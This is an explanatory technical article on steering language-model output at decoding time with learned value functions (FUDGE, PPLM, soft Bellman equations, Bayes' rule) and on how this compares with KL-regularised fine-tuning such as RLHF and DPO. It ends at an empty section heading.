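# Steering language models at decoding time with learned value functions, and how it compares with fine-tuning

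## What decoding-time steering is

Decoding-time steering methods control the text a language model generates without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Decoding is the stage at which the model's predictions become text, one small piece at a time. At each step, a second model, often a smaller one, estimates how well the finished text would turn out under each possible continuation. The steering method then raises the probability of continuations with good estimates and lowers the rest. Researchers have used such methods to keep text on topic, reduce insults, complete rhyming couplets and solve more mathematics problems. Decoding-time steering is also called controlled generation, guided decoding or inference-time alignment.

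Language models are trained to predict the next word across very large datasets, but users want them to follow instructions helpfully and safely. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, traces the need for alignment to this mismatch. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this "generator improvement" and contrast it with "inference-time add-on" methods, which leave the base model (the model being steered) frozen. They note that fine-tuned models are efficient to run but leave little room to change the goal afterwards.

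### From prefix to next token

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of more than 20,000 entries. Its input at any moment is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token generated so far. From the prefix the model computes one number for each entry in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

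π_ref(z | s) = exp(ℓ_z) / Σ_z′ exp(ℓ_z′)

Here s is the prefix, z a candidate token, ℓ_z its logit, and π_ref the base model.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the top few candidates. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats both as choices of a distribution, with greedy decoding as the extreme case that puts all the probability on one token. This view suits steering because a steering method replaces the model's distribution with a different one just before the draw. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the token probabilities at each step, so changing them at any step changes which finished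 texts are likely.

### A reward that arrives only at the end

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The reply must be polite, so a classifier reads each finished reply and returns a reward r of 1 if it is polite and 0 if it is rude. For a mathematics problem, the reward might instead come from a rule that checks the answer, and for general helpfulness, from a reward model trained on human preferences. Because the reward is available only for a finished reply, the decoder can't use it directly to choose the third word, for example. Mudgal and colleagues define the reward as zero for every token except the one that ends the sequence.

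Candidate next words differ in the replies they tend to lead to, and a check on the words themselves can miss this. For example, a reply might so far read "That is", with all the probability for the next word split between "not", "your" and "awful". The check would mark down "awful" and pass "your", but "That is awful, I'm so sorry" is a polite reply and "That is your problem" isn't. The word "not" could lead to "not what we wanted for you" or to "not our fault".

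One can measure that directly. Append "awful", let the base model finish the reply, score the result, and do this a hundred times. Each such continuation to the end is a rollout. If ninety of the hundred come out polite, the average reward is 0.9, and this average is an estimate of the Q-function for that prefix and that candidate token. The value function V is the same kind of average for a prefix alone, with no candidate singled out:

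V(s) = average of r over the base model's continuations of s

Q(s, z) = V(s followed by z)

The second line holds because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, spell out. With a reward of 0 or 1 the value has an even plainer meaning. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, whose reward marks a reply as safe or unsafe, read it as the probability that the finished reply will be safe. In the shop it is the probability of a polite ending. With invented numbers:

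| Token after "That is" | Base probability | Q (chance of a polite ending) | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| your | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| awful | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The prefix "That is" has a value of 0.51, the average of the Q column weighted by the base probabilities. Weighting by the steered probabilities in the last column instead gives 0.71. Steering this one step therefore raises the chance of a polite reply by 20 percentage points, even if the base model generates the rest of the reply unsteered.

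Running a hundred rollouts for every candidate at every step would take far more compute than generating the reply. Steering methods therefore train a model to predict the average from the prefix. The literature usually calls this learned predictor a value function. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. In *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the prefix is the state, the next token (or block of tokens) is the action, and the language model is the policy that chooses actions.

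Why not simply take "awful" every time? Because the reward covers politeness and nothing else. A decoder that chased it without limit could end up apologising to a customer who had only asked about opening hours. The standard safeguard is to measure how far the new distribution π has moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_z π(z | s) · log( π(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) )

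The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts more weight on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For the table above, it is about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Summed over a whole reply, the per-token divergences equal, on average, the divergence between the two distributions over complete replies. Most methods balance the gain in reward against this drift by subtracting a penalty of η per unit of KL divergence. The steering strength is λ = 1/η, and λ = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. Zhou and colleagues credit the penalty with reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward, and catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses abilities it had before.

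### What fine-tuning does instead

The simplest way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning on filtered data. The shop collects old replies, keeps the polite ones, and trains the model to predict them token by token. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) calls this filtered fine-tuning and rates it as easy to use but limited in what it can improve, since the model learns to copy good examples without learning what made them good. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) points out that the model also learns everything else about the new data, not only the attribute its developers wanted. If the politest replies in the archive all concern refunds, the model may start offering refunds.

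In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, the reward scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The usual aim is to maximise the average of r minus η times the KL divergence from the starting model, the same trade-off as above. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), r comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of replies. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains a value function alongside the model to estimate whether a token led to more reward than expected. Zhou and colleagues point out that PPO's value function has to track a policy that keeps changing, while the one they use for steering has a fixed target. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced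 in 2024 and which has since become a common choice for training on reasoning, has no value function. It samples a group of replies to one prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a reply gets that reply's credit. With three polite replies and one rude one, each polite reply gets about +0.58 and the rude one −1.73.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the sampling and the separate reward model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, lay out the derivation. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model π* gives a reply y to a prompt x the probability

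π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / η ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = η log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + η log Z(x). When two replies answer the same prompt, the Z term is the same for both and cancels in the comparison. So one can take pairs in which people preferred one reply to the other and train the language model on them directly, with η times its log-ratio to the starting model standing in for the reward.

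The formula for π* describes a target distribution. Fine-tuning reaches it by changing the model's weights once, before generation, while decoding-time steering leaves π_ref unchanged and computes the adjustment during generation.

### Best-of-K

Best-of-K, the simplest method that leaves the weights unchanged, needs no value function. It samples K complete replies from the base model, scores each with the reward, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If half of the base model's replies are polite, four samples contain at least one polite reply 94% of the time. The distribution of chosen replies also stays close to the base model's, with a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 for K = 4 and 3.2 for K = 64.

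But best-of-K can only select from what the base model already produces. If one reply in a hundred is acceptable, four samples will include an acceptable one about 4% of the time. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, had people rate text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Picking the best of several samples raised the share with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%, but the share on a requested topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%. They attribute the larger gain for sentiment to the fact that negative sentences, for example, are already fairly common in unsteered output. Best-of-K also adds a delay, because nothing can go to the user until all K replies are complete.

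*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes sequence-level methods such as best-of-K, which choose among complete responses, from token-level methods, which change next-token probabilities during generation. Most work on steering has been on token-level methods.

### How the methods developed

Around 2017 and 2018, several groups tested whether they could control a language model through its output probabilities alone. They used weighted decoding, which factors a score for the desired attribute into the choice of each next word. A list of topic words or a classifier supplied the score, which was based on the text so far plus the candidate word. Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of control often reduced fluency and coherence.

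With their own system, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM, 2019), they instead tested whether a very small attribute model could redirect a large language model by changing its internal state. The attribute model was either a bag of words for a topic or a single-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that they steered. At each step, PPLM runs the language model forward and measures how strongly the attribute shows. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) would strengthen the attribute, and shifts the activations that way 3 to 10 times before drawing the next token. To keep the text fluent, the shifts also reduce the KL divergence from the unmodified model, and PPLM draws the token from a mix of the altered and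 original distributions.

In a head-to-head comparison, human raters judged PPLM's output to be on topic 47.8% of the time and weighted decoding's 35.7%. For sentiment, PPLM's output matched the target 61.1% of the time and weighted decoding's 18.9%, about the same as GPT-2 without steering. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting activations works better than reweighting outputs. The comparison slightly favors PPLM, since its figures include picking the best of several samples. It also tested only an early form of weighted decoding. Given a bag of words, that form can raise the probability of only the listed words, whereas PPLM also brought in related words before any listed word appeared.

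PPLM combines activation editing with control of the output, which later work separates more clearly. Many researchers now use "steering" to mean editing activations inside the network's layers. *GrAInS* (2025), which takes this approach, contrasts it with decoding methods that work entirely at the output layer, and *Beyond Tokens* lists latent-space manipulation and decoding algorithms as separate categories. Activation editing requires access to the model's internals and usually doesn't involve predicting how the text will end. It is a separate subject, and the methods covered here after PPLM all act on output probabilities or on samples.

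*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token with a larger GPT-2, against 0.060 for the model alone. GeDi reduced this to 0.095 seconds by scoring every candidate token more efficiently. Yang and Klein instead used a classifier that predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, and reweighting outputs with it beat PPLM. Snell and colleagues then asked whether a value function learned from recorded text could lead to better behaviour than that text contains. Mudgal and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2023, tied the objective that reweighting optimises to the KL-penalised one.

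Papers since 2025 have re-examined assumptions in these designs. Zhou and colleagues argue that controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' method, guides the base model by the wrong average of the reward. They also use a 1-billion-parameter value model to guide a 70-billion-parameter language model. Einbinder and colleagues ask how to avoid changing replies that would have been safe anyway, since any change risks harming helpfulness or style for no gain. Hu and colleagues question whether every token needs steering. In their experiments, with a separate reward model as the judge, nearly all the models did best when the value function steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering the rest brought no further improvement and sometimes made the replies worse.

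## The rule that reweights each next token

Most steering methods approximate one exact rule for changing next-token probabilities. The rule comes from finding the distribution over complete replies that best trades off average reward against KL divergence, then working out which next-token probabilities produce that distribution.

### The best distribution over complete replies

For a prompt x, the objective gives a score J to any distribution π over complete replies y:

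J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − η · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The sum is the average reward, and the KL divergence here compares distributions over complete replies. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring distribution puts all its probability on the best reply, or shares it among replies that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward wouldn't prevent it. Even if r matched human preferences perfectly, the shop would send identical text to every customer who wrote the same message. Researchers who maximised reward alone have reported less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to code generation.

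With the penalty in place, the best distribution is the π* from which DPO's derivation starts, and a few lines of algebra show why. Writing out the KL divergence and gathering everything under one sum gives

J(π) = −η Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/η) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets don't sum to one. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it. The objective becomes

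J(π) = η log Z(x) − η · KL( π ‖ π* )

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/η ) / Z(x)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best distribution, with a score of η log Z(x). Any other distribution scores lower by exactly η times its KL divergence from π*. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this identity as the central equation of variational inference in the notation of reinforcement learning. Variational inference is a family of methods for approximating one distribution with another.

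If η = 0.5, the exponential multiplies the probability of a polite reply (r = 1) relative to a rude one (r = 0) by e² ≈ 7.4. At η = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because Z(x) cancels it.

### Summing over every possible ending

A decoder can't draw from π* directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every reply the model could write. With a vocabulary of 20,000 entries, there are about 10²¹⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens. At each step, the decoder needs the probability under π* that token z follows prefix s.

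To find it, take the total probability under π* of all replies that begin with s followed by z, and divide by the total for all replies that begin with s. Because the base model's probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, the factors for the tokens already in s appear in both totals and cancel. The factor for z appears only in the numerator, and the factors for later tokens turn each sum into an average over the base model's continuations. The result is

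π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · E[ exp(r/η) | s, z ] / E[ exp(r/η) | s ]

Here E[ · | s, z ] means the average over the base model's continuations after adding z. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities sum to one. The exact steering method therefore multiplies each candidate's base probability by its average of exp(r/η) and rescales. One could estimate that average with a hundred rollouts per candidate, as for the Q-function, but averaging exp(r/η) instead of r.

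Ordinary language models involve a similar sum. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that, for a distribution over whole texts, computing an exact next-token probability requires summing over all possible later tokens. A left-to-right model replaces this sum with a learned estimate. The base model has already learned the part of the sum for ordinary text, so a steering method has to learn only the part that the reward adds.

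### The soft value

Taking the logarithm of the average and multiplying by η puts it on the same scale as the reward. This is the soft value:

V_η(s) = η log E[ exp(r/η) | s ]

The soft value differs from the plain average of r because the exponential gives good outcomes extra weight. If one in ten continuations of a prefix earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the plain average is 0.1, while the soft value is about 0.105 at η = 10, 0.16 at η = 1 and 0.77 at η = 0.1. *Soft Policy Optimization* notes that the soft value runs from the average reward when the penalty is very heavy to the maximum reward when the penalty vanishes. Zhou and colleagues object to the use of the plain average in controlled decoding, and they construct a small decision tree in which using it leads to the wrong branch.

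Although only a tenth of continuations succeed, the value is 0.77 because it is the best score any policy can achieve from that prefix after subtracting the KL penalty. At η = 0.1, the best policy succeeds almost every time. To do so, it must concentrate on a tenth of the base model's continuations, which produces a divergence of about log 10 = 2.3 nats and a penalty of 0.23 after multiplying by η. Subtracting that penalty from a success rate of nearly 1 leaves 0.77. At η = 1, the penalty for the same shift would be 2.3, which exceeds the reward for success, so the best policy raises its success rate only to 23%.

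The soft value also obeys a recursion. For a finished reply it equals the reward, and for shorter prefixes it follows from the values one token ahead:

V_η(finished reply) = r

Q_η(s, z) = V_η(s followed by z)

V_η(s) = η log Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · exp( Q_η(s, z)/η )

π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · exp( [Q_η(s, z) − V_η(s)]/η )

These are the soft Bellman equations for text generation with a reward at the end. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation is any formula that links the value now to the value one step later. In principle, one could start from all finished replies, compute the values of all prefixes one token shorter, and work back to the prompt.

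Rearranging the line for π* shows how the reward at the end of the reply reaches individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the identity for rewards at any step. With a reward only at the end, it reduces, for every token before the last, to

η log( π*(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) = V_η(s followed by z) − V_η(s)

The steering method raises a token's log-probability in proportion to how much that token increases the soft value. A token that leaves the soft value unchanged keeps its base probability, which fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that many tokens need no steering. Summing the identity over a whole reply cancels every intermediate value and leaves r(x, y) − V_η(x). The token probabilities therefore multiply to exactly the π* derived for complete replies, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also proves. Rafailov and colleagues use a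 slightly different convention that includes the base model's log-probability in Q, which lets them read a DPO-trained model's logits as a Q-function.

### Why appending a token matters

A single average over rollouts can replace the recursion only because appending a token is deterministic. The only randomness is in which token is drawn, and a steering method controls that by changing the token probabilities.

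In other problems, the same action can lead to different next states. The model might call a tool, for example, or wait for a customer's answer. The soft Bellman equations then have an extra average in them:

Q_η(s, z) = average of V_η(s′) over the possible next states s′

In V_η, the average is outside the logarithm, so the exponentials no longer combine into one average over complete rollouts. Using the rollout formula anyway gives η log E[ exp(V_η(s′)/η) ], which is never smaller than the correct average and can be much larger.

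Suppose the shop's model can query a parcel-tracking service that responds one time in ten. If the service responds, the customer gets a full reply with a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reply is useless and the reward is 0. The model can instead skip the query and send a partial reply, which always has a reward of 0.5. The base model picks each option half the time, and η = 0.1. The rollout formula gives the query a soft value of 0.77, so the steered model queries 94% of the time. The correct recursion gives it a value of 0.1, so the steered model queries about 2% of the time. In pure text generation, 0.77 would be right because the model could choose the words that lead to success, but here it can't control whether the service responds.

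Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the resulting behaviour as optimistic and risk-seeking. One very good outcome dominates the calculation even when bad outcomes are far more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence its environment's dynamics. Both works correct this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the agent's choices, which puts the average back outside the logarithm.

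Whether transitions are deterministic matters more as language models use tools more. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic when a tool, such as a calculator, adds no randomness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that external systems may respond unpredictably and that an agent may be unable to undo its actions. For such cases, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) defines the optimal values and policies recursively and includes outside messages in the process.

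*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy. It steers agents that shop on a simulated website or run simulated experiments. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, then duplicates promising runs and drops poor ones. When an operator can discard an unlucky run, selection also affects which tool responses are kept, and the rollout formula describes the result fairly. The formula would mislead an operator whose agent has only one attempt, such as an agent that sends real refunds.

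### Bayes' rule as a special case

Yang and Klein reached their reweighting rule from probability theory, without mentioning a reward or a penalty. They wanted text with an attribute a, such as formality, so they needed the base model's next-token probabilities given that the finished text will have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supplies them:

P(z | s, a) ∝ P(a | s followed by z) · P(z | s)

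The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be rescaled at the end to sum to 1. The factor P(z | s) is the base model's probability, and a classifier that reads prefixes can estimate the other factor.

If the reward in the KL-penalised problem is r = log P(a | full text) and η = 1, then exp(r/η) is P(a | full text). Averaging this over the base model's continuations of s followed by z gives P(a | s followed by z), the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule and the KL-regularised rule therefore give the same next-token probabilities.

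Suppose the shop wants formal replies, and the base model is choosing the first word. It gives "Hey" a probability of 0.5, "Hello" 0.3 and "Dear" 0.2. The chances that a reply starting with each word will be formal are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of leading to a formal reply gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18. These add up to 0.41, which is the base model's chance of writing a formal reply, and dividing by 0.41 gives new probabilities of 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. "Hello" and "Dear" end up equally likely because the higher base probability of "Hello" offsets its lower chance of leading to a formal reply.

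A yes/no reward with an adjustable η gives a slightly different rule. Let r be 1 for a formal reply and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance of a formal reply after a candidate token. A fraction p of the continuations contribute e^(1/η) to the average and the rest contribute 1, so the weight on the token is

E[ exp(r/η) | s, z ] = 1 + p · ( e^(1/η) − 1 )

At η = 1 the three weights are 1.17, 2.03 and 2.55, too close together to change the base model's preferences much. At η = 0.1 they are about 2,200, 13,200 and 19,800. The 1 in the formula is then negligible, so the weights are almost exactly proportional to p and the result matches Bayes' rule to two decimal places.

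| First word | Base probability | Chance of a formal reply | Steered by Bayes' rule | Yes/no reward, η = 1 | Yes/no reward, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Dear | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

These columns cover only the first word. If exact steering continues to the end of the reply, the share of formal replies rises from 41% to 65% at η = 1 and to above 99.9% at η = 0.1. The KL divergences over complete replies are 0.12 and 0.89 nats, respectively. Lowering η below 0.1 would increase the share and the divergence by almost nothing, since a policy that always writes formal replies and otherwise follows the base model diverges from it by log(1/0.41) = 0.89 nats. This maximum divergence is higher for a rarer attribute, at 4.6 nats if one reply in a hundred has it.

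With a perfect classifier, Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, solves the KL-regularised problem exactly for the logarithmic reward. Zhou and colleagues write that FUDGE doesn't solve this problem, which is correct for a yes/no reward at η = 1, where multiplying by p steers harder than the optimum does.

A natural way to steer harder is to multiply the classifier's logits by a constant, but Yang and Klein observe that this departs from the Bayesian factorisation. Squaring the three chances, a similar shortcut, illustrates the effect. The first-word probabilities become 0.02, 0.39 and 0.59. If every finished reply is plainly formal or plainly informal, following Bayes' rule to the end already makes all of them formal, so squaring can't raise the share of formal replies. It only shifts the mix towards those that begin with "Dear".

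### The target that fine-tuning shares

KL-regularised fine-tuning has the same target, π*, which Korbak and colleagues interpret in Bayesian terms. The base model is the prior, a starting belief about what text to write. The factor exp(r/η) acts as evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated belief. Under this interpretation, fine-tuning is variational inference, because it searches the distributions that a network can represent for one close to the posterior. Decoding-time methods sample from an approximation of the posterior without storing it in a network.

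The simplest sampling method is to generate a reply, discard it if it lacks the attribute, and try again. This samples from exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule describes. If 41% of replies are formal, getting a formal one takes about 2.4 attempts on average, and if only one in a thousand is formal, it takes a thousand. Next-token steering with a perfect value function would sample from the same distribution in one attempt.

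*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats the KL-regularised target as one case of a more general sampling problem. Its "twist functions", which guide partial texts towards the target, serve as the value function. Hwang and colleagues rely on the shared optimum because the companies behind many leading models sell access to outputs but not to weights. Outside developers can't train those models by reinforcement learning, but they can still sample towards the distribution that such training would aim for.

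If fine-tuning and steering both worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the text which one had produced it. Any difference comes from approximation, the compute each method needs, or where the result is stored. Fine-tuning stores it in the weights, for one reward and one value of η. For a yes/no reward, a steering method's predictor needs to supply only p, and η enters the formula during decoding, so an operator can change the steering strength without retraining.

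Fine-tuning and steering approximate π* with different kinds of error. Fine-tuning minimises KL( π ‖ π* ), an average over the replies that the tuned model generates. The penalty is therefore small if the model drops some good kinds of reply, but large if it generates replies that are very rare under π*. Gaps in the training data can also cause errors. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that zero training loss recovers π* for every feasible reply, but the proof requires the training samples to cover those replies. In steering, the errors come from the value function and can build up token by token. If the predicted soft values are off by at most ε, each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε/η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is 0.2 nats per token, or up to 20 nats over a hundred tokens. A smaller η makes steering stronger but raises this bound, so strong steering needs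 more accurate values than weak steering does.

Any fault in the reward affects both approaches. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in the Bayesian view because it separates a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one, and a better algorithm fixes only the approximation. Reward models are far from perfect targets. In two well-known RLHF projects that they cite, annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

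They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without a divergence penalty degrades the text, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work comparably well. This argument is about what best explains the success of fine-tuning, and the equality of the two optima doesn't depend on it. They also concede that the Bayesian view has yet to explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. π* describes where training should end, so it gives little information about how training gets there.

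### What the base model can't write

The rule multiplies base probabilities, so a token with a base probability of zero stays at zero however high its value is. The same is true of complete replies. The KL penalty enforces this limit, because a distribution that put any probability on text the base model can't produce would have an infinite KL divergence from the base model.

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in theory every token remains possible. Decoders introduce zeros when they discard unlikely candidates. Yang and Klein consider only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step to save computation, and they list this as one reason their method can't guarantee the attribute. If a rhyme needs the word ranked 201st, their classifier never scores it.

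Steering also has trouble when the base model rarely succeeds. With a yes/no reward, exact steering multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/η). If the base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, steering raises its success rate to about 2.7 in a million at η = 1, 2.2% at η = 0.1, and over 99% at η = 0.05. But these figures assume exact soft values, which in practice have to be learned from examples, and the base model would need a million rollouts, on average, to produce a single success. The learning guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove for yes/no rewards reflects this difficulty, with terms that grow like 1/p as the chance of success p shrinks, whatever the value of η.

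KL-regularised fine-tuning has the same limit because it has the same optimum. Other kinds of training do not have this limit. For example, if the shop needs replies in Welsh and the base model has seen almost no Welsh, supervised fine-tuning on Welsh text can raise the probability of words that the base model would hardly ever sample.

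## Future discriminators and FUDGE

A future discriminator is the classifier needed to apply Bayes' rule. It estimates from a prefix the probability that the finished text will have a given attribute. Yang and Klein built FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) around such classifiers and tested it on couplet completion, topic control and translation. Their 2021 results come from models that are very small by current standards, but developers still use the design.

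### One training example per prefix

Training starts from finished texts, each with a yes/no label. Each text is cut into all its prefixes, and every prefix gets the label of the whole text. Suppose the shop's archive holds the polite reply "That is awful, I'm so sorry" and the rude reply "That is your problem". The first supplies "That", "That is", "That is awful" and so on, all labelled polite. The second supplies "That", "That is", "That is your" and "That is your problem", all labelled rude. The prefix "That is" appears once with each label, so a classifier trained with the usual loss for probabilities does best by giving it 0.5, the share of archived replies with this beginning that are polite. An ordinary classifier therefore learns to forecast, because the label on each prefix also depends on the text that comes after it.

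The forecast reflects how the training texts continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue the same prefix. For couplets and topics, Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch by training on 10 million samples from GPT2-Medium, the 345-million-parameter model they steered. For translation, they trained on English sentences from a dataset with formality labels.

Most of FUDGE's classifiers are LSTMs, small networks that process text one token at a time. During generation, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, appends each to the prefix and runs the classifier on the result. It adds the log of the classifier's probability to the log of the base probability, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The classifier and the base model must split text into the same tokens, but FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities. Considering more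 than 200 candidates helps little. On the topic task, the main score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

### Why "pretty" comes before "clear"

One of the couplets shows what the forecast adds. The first line, by Shakespeare, ends in "fear", and the steered model had to follow it with a rhyming line of exactly ten syllables. It wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear."

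After "That's", the line has used seven of its ten syllables. "Clear" would fit the sentence and rhymes with "fear", so a check on the text so far would reward it. The model would then need two more syllables, though, and they would also have to end in the right sound. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but its two syllables leave room for "clear" as the tenth. A classifier trained on the labels of finished lines can score "pretty" above "clear" at that point, because lines that continue with "pretty" more often end correctly.

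Something similar happened in topic control. The model was steered towards a list of words about space, and it wrote about a "mysterious ship" although "ship" wasn't on the list. A few words later the ship landed on "Earth", which was on the list.

Some attributes don't need a forecast because a program can tell from a prefix whether the text has already broken the required pattern. Yang and Klein point to Hafez, an earlier poetry system that enforces metre and rhyme by rejecting any word that breaks the pattern at each step, and they accept that such a system could complete every couplet correctly. Formality can't be checked this way, since one can't list the words that make a formal ending impossible.

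### The three experiments

For the couplets, Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, every second one stressed), rhyme with the first and end a sentence. A program checked all three conditions against a pronouncing dictionary.

In the topic experiment, the model continued 20 neutral openings on each of seven topics, three times each, for 420 texts of 80 tokens. Each topic was given as a list of words. The score is the average number of different words per text that come from a second, hidden list of related words, so that a model isn't rewarded for reciting the first list. A score of 0.59 therefore means 0.59 related words per text, not a 59% success rate.

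The translation experiment used Marian, a Spanish–English translation model, as the base model and transcripts of informal Spanish conversations as the input. A separately trained classifier rated the formality of the translations. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, tested whether the model's translations kept the meaning of the Spanish. The references were English versions that people had rewritten to be more fluent.

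| Experiment and measure | Base model | Fine-tuned | PPLM | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets: share correct | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Couplets: perplexity | 44.3 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 70.9 |
| Topics: hidden-list words per text | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Topics: perplexity | 37.1 | 24.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 |
| Translation: average formality | 0.45 | – | – | 0.51 |
| Translation: BLEU | 16.98 | – | – | 17.96 |

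Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, here the original GPT. It rose on the couplets partly because few ordinary sentences scan and rhyme. An automatic grammar score also fell, from 0.52 to 0.44, matching the fine-tuned model's score. Shakespeare's own second lines passed the check only 45% of the time and had a perplexity of 333.8. The dictionary lacks many of his words and the program rejects his looser rhymes, so these results reflect the limits of the metrics more than the quality of his poetry.

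PPLM, which steers by changing activations, failed on every couplet. Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme classifiers performed very poorly. They suspect that the base model's last hidden layer, which the classifiers take as input, doesn't expose the relevant information.

In topic control, FUDGE scored higher than PPLM on the automatic measure, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human raters found a clear difference, judging 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's. They rated fluency at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. In the comparison with the fine-tuned model, raters judged 76% of FUDGE's texts and 24% of the fine-tuned model's to be on topic. The comparison left out PPLM's usual final step of picking the best of several samples.

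Yang and Klein also tried weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus to every listed word. It scored 0.14, below the unsteered model, because it kept repeating the list. This is some evidence that looking ahead helps, but FUDGE also replaces the fixed bonus with a learned score, which could explain part of the difference.

FUDGE's translation gains are modest, and many of its edits only correct punctuation or capitalisation. With a base model already fine-tuned on the conversations, FUDGE raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48 and left BLEU almost unchanged (22.03 to 22.18). Using a second model to rewrite the finished translations in a formal style raised formality to 0.96, but BLEU dropped to 7.87 because much of the meaning was lost.

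### How strong was the fine-tuning baseline?

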